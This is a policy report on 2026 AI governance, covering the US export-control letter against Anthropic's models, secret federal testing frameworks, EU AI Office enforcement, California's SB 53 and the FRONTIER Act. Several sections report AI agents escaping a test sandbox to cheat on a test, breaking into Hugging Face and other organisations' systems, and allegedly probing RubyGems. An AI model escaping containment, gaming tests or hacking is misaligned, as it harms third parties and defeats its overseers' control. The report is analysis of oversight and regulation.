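Commerce used one of those powers ten days later, on 12 June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. An American company had reportedly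 told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and obtain working code for attacks.

Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably screen its users by nationality. Americans lost access too, although the letter was about foreigners. None of the state frontier-model laws gives officials such a power, and the European Commission's equivalent did not take effect until August.

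Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found several problems with applying them here:

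- Commerce had earlier tried to control a model's weights, but never a model as such. The statute covers information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one.
- The letter treated use over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce had advised companies that remote use of software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. A bill to give the department that power was still before Congress.
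- The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadians.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it is unclear whether Congress had authorised this response.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and for Anthropic's foreign staff, writing in a letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026). The letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. Commerce ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, while the suit was still undecided.

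The episode shows that the federal government can get a commercial model offline within days without any AI statute. It is a poor guide to whether the government could do so again, because Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality. With such a check, it could have kept serving Americans, and export law would have given Commerce no obvious way to object. A developer that builds one now would be better protected against a similar letter. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly alternative: Commerce would identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control that applies to every developer.

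### Testing agreements and a framework nobody can read

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed in 2024 to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, access to major models for testing "prior to and following their public release". According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements do not provide for making the test results public and do not cover every frontier developer.

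Trump's June order gave the leading role to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. Commerce, which houses CAISI, got only a consulting role. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials had also been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That raised concerns about independence, because a technical finding is harder to trust if political staff can influence it before anyone else sees it.

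The framework the June order called for was ready in early August. On 4 August officials reviewed the draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes complaints from smaller developers, who cannot easily prepare for a test whose terms only their larger competitors have seen.

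The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the early access its work depends on. The NSA's deputy director has said the agency wants access to "all" models, but would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

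On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to give oversight staff enough authority to prevent hacking by models, to accept outside audits, and to have a board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", that the White House announced no means of enforcing it, and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

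In December the White House set deadlines for the companies' promises. The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and meet deadlines for control standards and board reviews in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Illinois doesn't require an auditor until a year later, but it can fine companies that ignore its law.

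### The Biden and Trump orders compared

| | Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Trump's Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models) and owners of very large computing clusters | Developers who choose to take part, if the NSA's director designates their model |
| Which harms count? | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other serious risks | Cyberattacks |
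| What must the developer do? | Report its training plans, its security and the results of any safety tests | Nothing; it may offer up to 30 days of access |
| Who checks? | Commerce, by reading the reports | The NSA and other agencies, by examining the model |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison for wilfully withholding information | None |
| Can government stop a model? | No | No |

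Biden's order was formally stricter, because it required developers to report to the Commerce Department. Officials could still learn more under Trump's order, because the NSA can run its own tests if a company agrees, whereas Biden's Commerce Department relied on tests that companies had chosen to run. The export-control letter, which was not based on either order, was more drastic than anything in them.

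### Is the testing really voluntary?

Many observers think developers no longer have a real choice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion. The foundation is a technology think tank friendly to much of Trump's agenda and the center is a progressive critic of it, so partisanship does not explain their agreement.

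Their evidence is mainly what OpenAI did next. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 and, at their request, released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No rule required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products, and the Defense Department had been trying since February to have Anthropic labelled a "supply chain risk".

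The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. It argues that because the criteria are secret, a president could give one party's campaign access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or delay one company while letting a rival his family had invested in go ahead. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

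Just Security disagrees, arguing that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose compulsory permits because the June order invokes no statute that would support them. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step, and both OpenAI and Anthropic returned their models to general sale within weeks.

The legal point is probably right about the order, but the letter to Anthropic did invoke statutes, however doubtfully, and the pressure works even if no court hears the case. A lawsuit takes months, and a frontier model may lead its competitors for only a few months. A developer in that position will usually accept a two-week delay rather than sue the department that controls its exports.

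"Licensing" is therefore a fair name for what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July 2026, but the arrangement lacks most of what makes a licence useful. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, expect a decision and appeal against a refusal, and the public can expect that nobody operates without one. Under this arrangement, a company that cooperates has none of those protections, and the public has no such assurance because a company with good lawyers might defy the government and release its model anyway. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress should legislate because executive measures are so easy to undo. The Center for American Progress also supports legislation, and would give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

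## 2025 to 2026: how new and older laws have been enforced

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into another company's systems. The Commission has since used the mildest of those powers, which is to demand information. In late November it was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In the United States, the most visible action against developers has come under consumer-protection laws much older than any frontier-model statute.

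### The AI Office's first requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

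Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Officials wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. They also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. Virkkunen would not name the recipients. She said some developers had received no request because officials had been in close contact with them for months.

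The office separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Many had published no summary of their training data, or one with little detail. The office questioned more companies about copyright than about safety, probably because officials can easily see from outside when a summary is missing but need a company's help to detect weak security.

If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine only if it fails to answer that one too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers as a sequence designed to escalate, so starting with questions was to be expected.

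The office may also lack the staff to go much faster. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models, which it needs because such a small unit can't watch every developer itself. By early October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

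Draft procedural rules suggest that officials expect some cases to take years. The Commission ordinarily has five years to impose a fine. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by delaying, but a fine in 2036 for a breach in 2026 would come many model generations too late to make the original model safer.

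### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, escaped a closed test environment during an internal test of their hacking abilities. They got out by exploiting a flaw in another company's software that its makers did not yet know about, then reached the internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan says the models were trying to cheat on the test, and calls this the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems.

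In July, the AI Act already required OpenAI to report serious incidents "without undue delay," but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to do so. The closest incident category in the Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed, is a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but might not require one for future incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that even this report was required. They can disagree because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that the victim discovers and repairs may cause none of these, even if it shows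 that a model has alarming capabilities.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's notification. The two accounts could both be true if the blog post came first or if the AI Office didn't share the report, but in either case officials depended on OpenAI to tell them about the hack.

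OpenAI's handling of a second incident shows how fragile that dependence is. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the episode. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into their own improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The Commission had not accused OpenAI of a breach.

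A company has some reason to read "serious incident" narrowly, since a report invites questions. The Commission has tried to reduce that deterrent by stating in its reporting template that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out. But clearer examples of what counts would probably help more, because a company that honestly misreads the threshold needs guidance.

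### What the Commission did about the incidents

The Commission issued sterner warnings before it took stronger action. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers it was "high time" to "get their house in order", and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

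A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One topic was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests to providers of the most advanced models but did not name the companies.

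Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says a provider's duties apply from the start of a large pretraining run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing.

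The Commission has the stronger argument about the duties. The Act expressly excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. OpenAI did not plan such a test, but it would be odd for a company to have fewer obligations because its experiment reached the real world by accident. The exemption also fits poorly if the model being tested is already on sale, as OpenAI's flagship was by the time the company confirmed the incident.

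The Commission's remedies are weaker, because a recall takes a model off the market and these models did their damage inside the developer's own operations. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using another. Pandit would prefer regulators to specify safeguards, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. The Commission's power to require a provider to reduce a systemic risk seems broad enough to allow this, if it applies to a model under test at all.

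### California's first year

California's SB 53 had been in force for almost seven months when OpenAI, which is based there, confirmed the Hugging Face hack. The law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody took OpenAI's weights, and loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round controls. Escaping from a closed environment gets round a control, but the clause also requires deception and a materially greater catastrophic risk, so a lawyer could plausibly have advised OpenAI that no report was due.

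The state may have a stronger claim under the duty to follow a published framework. If OpenAI promised containment in its framework and its staff did not provide it, the attorney general could seek a fine without showing that the hack was a reportable incident.

The one prominent complaint under SB 53 concerned a promise of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that risk level, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but the dispute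 shows a weakness in the law, because the company that writes a promise is also the first to interpret it.

California has published nothing about incident reports under SB 53, so the public cannot tell whether developers have filed any. The law exempts these reports from the state's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of them until 2027. That summary will be anonymised, so the public will still not know which company had which incident.

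### Consumer-protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate AI developers without an AI-specific statute. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence and does not mean the agency has found a violation.

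The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which allows it to act before a catastrophe. If a developer told customers that it tested every model for dangerous abilities but had skipped the tests, that could be deceptive even if no disaster followed. A practice can also be unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid.

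However, they are an indirect way of preventing one. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of the ban. Instead, it obtains an order, which may last 20 years and require outside assessments, and seeks penalties if the company violates that order. Such an order could give the federal government a form of compulsory audit that Congress has never enacted for AI. But a developer that openly accepted a large risk to the public would not have deceived anyone. The unfairness rule also protects consumers, and the people most at risk from an engineered pathogen may never have used the product.

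State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC by suing OpenAI, with eight filing on 14 October after Florida did so in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. The alleged harms to individuals are serious, but none is what California's legislature meant by catastrophic risk. A victory for the states might still make developers more careful about all their safety claims.

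A private lawsuit that bears more directly on the dangers of advanced AI seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. The claimant argues that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. An injunction would be a rare example of a judge imposing safety conditions on a frontier developer before anyone suffered physical harm, but the claimant would first have to persuade the judge that it had the right to sue over a break-in at Hugging Face.

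### Product liability

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link, which considerably helps people suing the developer of a model that nobody fully understands.

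The directive would still not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. A manufacturer also has defences, such as arguing that the product left its control against its will. Gori pointed out to Soares that this defence fits an escaped model well. Gori asked whether it should be enough that the developer didn't want the escape, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent one. The second approach would require judging the developer's conduct, which the law was designed to avoid.

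Neither this directive nor ordinary negligence law copes well with a harm larger than the company that caused it. A company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected cost from an accident is roughly

expected liability = p × min(H, W)

where p is the probability of the accident, H is the harm and W is what the company can pay. Suppose a safeguard costing $20 million would cut the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. To society it is worth $100 million. To a company with $50 billion it is worth only $5 million, so a company that cared about nothing but money would not buy it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

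Liability is still useful. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage, which the largest developers could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them good reason to avoid accidents on that scale. The incentive weakens as the harm grows beyond what they can pay. Insurance can extend it, but insurers can also run out of money. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when carelessness causes a smaller accident, courts award punitive damages large enough to reflect the uninsurable catastrophe it might have caused. The Hugging Face hack is the sort of near miss Weil has in mind, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the larger disaster was, which a court would need to set the damages.

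### Scores for published promises

Officials have tested few developers' compliance, so much of the evidence comes from researchers who score what companies publish. The strictest scoring is in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI. It rates twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development.

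The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter regulation, uses a broader method. For its December 2025 index, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including their frameworks, their research and their planning for much more powerful systems. No company got higher than a C+. The Seoul commitments tracker cited by CSIS was about as severe.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable results. It scores 16 companies' public conduct against the promises made in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, though a company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how would also score zero.

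These studies all found that the documents lack detail. They can show whether a company has made a checkable promise, which matters under laws like SB 53, but not whether it keeps its promises or whether its models are safe. They reach different conclusions about how well companies are doing because each measures something different. OpenAI's 83% may well have been a fair score for its disclosures, but a year later two of its models got out of its test environment. A developer could also raise its score just by writing better documents.

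METR, a group that evaluates AI models, came closer to checking the substance of a company's claims when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

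METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone scoring only the published report would therefore have been too generous. METR's review depended on Anthropic's cooperation, which a company with more to hide could have refused. In November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors move faster.

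## 2024 to 2026: bills in Congress on audits and stop orders

The Commerce Department had to stretch export law to get Anthropic's models taken offline in June 2026, because Congress had never given it a power meant for the purpose. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues had tried to create one in December 2024 with the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The evaluation would have measured how much the model increased a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. The office would have had 90 days to review the results and could have prohibited the release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced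 up to ten years in prison. The bill did not cover loss of control or internal use, and it did not clearly oblige a developer to wait for the review to finish. It expired when that Congress ended, about two weeks after it was introduced.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licences in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hand over whatever the programme requested, including code, training data and weights, and would owe at least $1 million for each day it broke the rules. The penalty is for refusing to take part, so a developer whose model did badly in the tests could apparently still release it. Officials would use the results to write a plan for permanent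 oversight within 360 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* and noted that it mentions nationalisation as a way of "preventing or managing" superintelligence.

### A three-year trade

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covers subjects from school lessons to layoff notices, but its provisions on state law and AI developers drew attention. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and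 follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and hire private auditors licensed by CAISI. CAISI would get up to $100 million a year.

The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the developers' duties would also expire after three years. Congress would then have to renew the arrangement or return the subject to the states.

The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "disastrous" in its statement *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought it the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, because it displaced so many state laws. That criticism seems right. A state law that made developers disclose their training data would probably have been displaced along with the frontier-model laws, even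 though the draft's audits dealt only with catastrophic risk and would not have replaced it.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records as referred to committee on 23 July with six sponsors from both parties. The full text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it:

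- A **frontier developer** has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A **large frontier developer** has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
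- A **very large frontier developer** has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period. A licensed private body must continually assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

The spending test is an improvement on California's test, which is based only on revenue. A start-up with modest sales and a huge research budget would need a framework under the federal bill but might not need one under SB 53. However, a laboratory must meet both the spending and revenue tests to leave the lowest tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would stay in that tier and, if it never released a model, would have to publish almost nothing. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so unlike the European Commission, they could not extend the rules to a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

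A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. No American state has such requirements, which is why a vague framework can satisfy SB 53. But the drafting needs work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill from Trahan's office says frameworks must meet the minimum requirements, but the section that creates the duty to have a framework does not mention them, and the fines apply to breaches of that section.

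The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit closely follows Illinois's, but its rules on incidents go further than any state's. California counts a theft of weights or a loss of control only if someone is hurt, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. Under the bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, also sought new wording on how developers contain their models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

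Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A developer that ignored its framework for a month could owe $30 million, while under SB 53 a court might count the same conduct as a single violation and fine the developer $1 million.

### Private bodies as judges of safety

Independent verification organisations assess very large developers. Each needs a licence from the under secretary, who must first find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its proposed tests and methods are adequate. The verifier has access to the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff, and reports to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven more to give its opinion of the plan. If the verifier later learns something that overturns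 its conclusion, such as an unexpected ability in a model, it must report again within a week.

The verifier's job would be more ambitious than that of an Illinois auditor, who checks whether a company kept its promises. The verifier would have to assess whether the promises were strict enough and whether the company's tests could have detected a danger.

Trahan's office argues in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, gives the better reason that adequate tests do not exist yet. A few small groups such as METR and Apollo Research do the strongest independent work with whatever access companies grant them, and guaranteed customers would attract money and talent to the field. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Daniel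 King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes the arrangement because it avoids writing technical standards into the statute that would soon be outdated.

Developers could shop around for a lenient verifier. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities, and the issuers of those securities were paying them. The bill's main protection is that a verifier would lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

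The threat of a lawsuit would put little extra pressure on licensed verifiers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue them only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance offered legal protection to developers that opted in. This bill instead makes assessment mandatory for developers, gives them no immunity, and protects the verifier. Some protection is probably unavoidable, since no small testing group could insure itself against liability for a pandemic.

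A larger weakness is that the bill does not clearly require the developer to follow the verifier's recommendations. The developer must respond to them, but the bill does not list ignoring them as a violation. The under secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might fix this. Until then, a verifier that found a model unacceptably risky, but not dangerous enough for an emergency order, could do little except publish its opinion.

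### Weighing benefit against risk

Everything the verifier does depends on a phrase in the bill's first definition, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer reaches this level if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The natural way to write this is

B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do.

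Take a model that should bring its users $50 billion in benefits but that could help someone kill a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, which is somewhat below the figure American agencies use, the harm comes to $10 trillion. The model is then acceptable as long as

p < $50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.005

or 1 in 200. Wasil and colleagues suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 for dangers of this kind, which is 500 times stricter. The bill's limit also loosens as a model becomes more useful. If the same model brought in $500 billion, a 1 in 20 chance of a million deaths would pass.

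The test has another defect, which is easier to fix. It compares totals without considering whether one more safeguard would be worth its cost. If the probability in the example were 0.4%, the expected harm would be $40 billion and the model would pass. A safeguard costing $100 million that halved the probability would prevent $20 billion in expected harm. The definition would not require that safeguard, though negligence law might well.

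Nobody can measure the probability p, either. If competent experts' estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the expected harm in the example ranges from $100 billion to $100 million, and the verifier's verdict depends on which experts the verifier consulted.

The standard still has some merit. Medicines regulators approve drugs that will kill a few patients because the drugs save many more, and a rule that considered only risk might block the release of a model that finds and repairs dangerous software flaws. The comparison is imperfect because trials measure how often a drug does harm, and the patient who takes the risk is usually the one who hopes to benefit, unlike the victims of a pandemic.

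The under secretary could fix much of this without a new law, because the bill lets the under secretary set minimum requirements for assessments. A rule could require verifiers to demand every safeguard that is worth its cost and to treat certain probabilities of harm as unacceptable whatever the benefit. However, the bill does not require the under secretary to write such a rule.

### Stop orders of 45 and 90 days

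The FRONTIER Act would also give the secretary of commerce a power that no American official clearly has now. If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary could suspend or restrict its release, its use inside the company or its development. An order could therefore halt a training run, which the EU's AI Act does not expressly allow. The procedure would go as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary can skip this if there is no time.
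2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The department must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at the latest. To keep the model restricted, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

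Anyone who disobeyed an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison. Orders would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless an order excluded them, later models trained largely on its outputs. But the secretary could not retrieve published weights, and an order would not bind someone who had downloaded them and had no connection to the developer.

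The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now but the disaster could be years away, though a court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent". Under either reading, the possible harm must be that large, so an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would justify an order only if officials could argue that the same model might do something far worse.

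The provisional order is the part most open to abuse. The department runs the hearing, and no court can review the order before a final one is issued, except on constitutional grounds, so a secretary could stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without defending it to a judge. The secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, and congressional committees must receive each order within three days. Those limits help, but losing 45 days of sales could still be very costly.

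The present arrangement, under which Commerce improvised its June letter to Anthropic, is worse than the procedure in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would make that procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. Commerce cited foreign intelligence services in its letter to Anthropic and would no doubt give that reason again.

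### The Senate draft and the November outline

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state laws. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, and the negotiators were still arguing about who would run the tests. No text had been published by 14 September.

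The FRONTIER Act requires developers to follow their frameworks and lets verifiers criticise them, but it does not include a general requirement to be careful. A duty of care would add that requirement and bring back the main idea of SB 1047, along with the dispute over how much care is enough.

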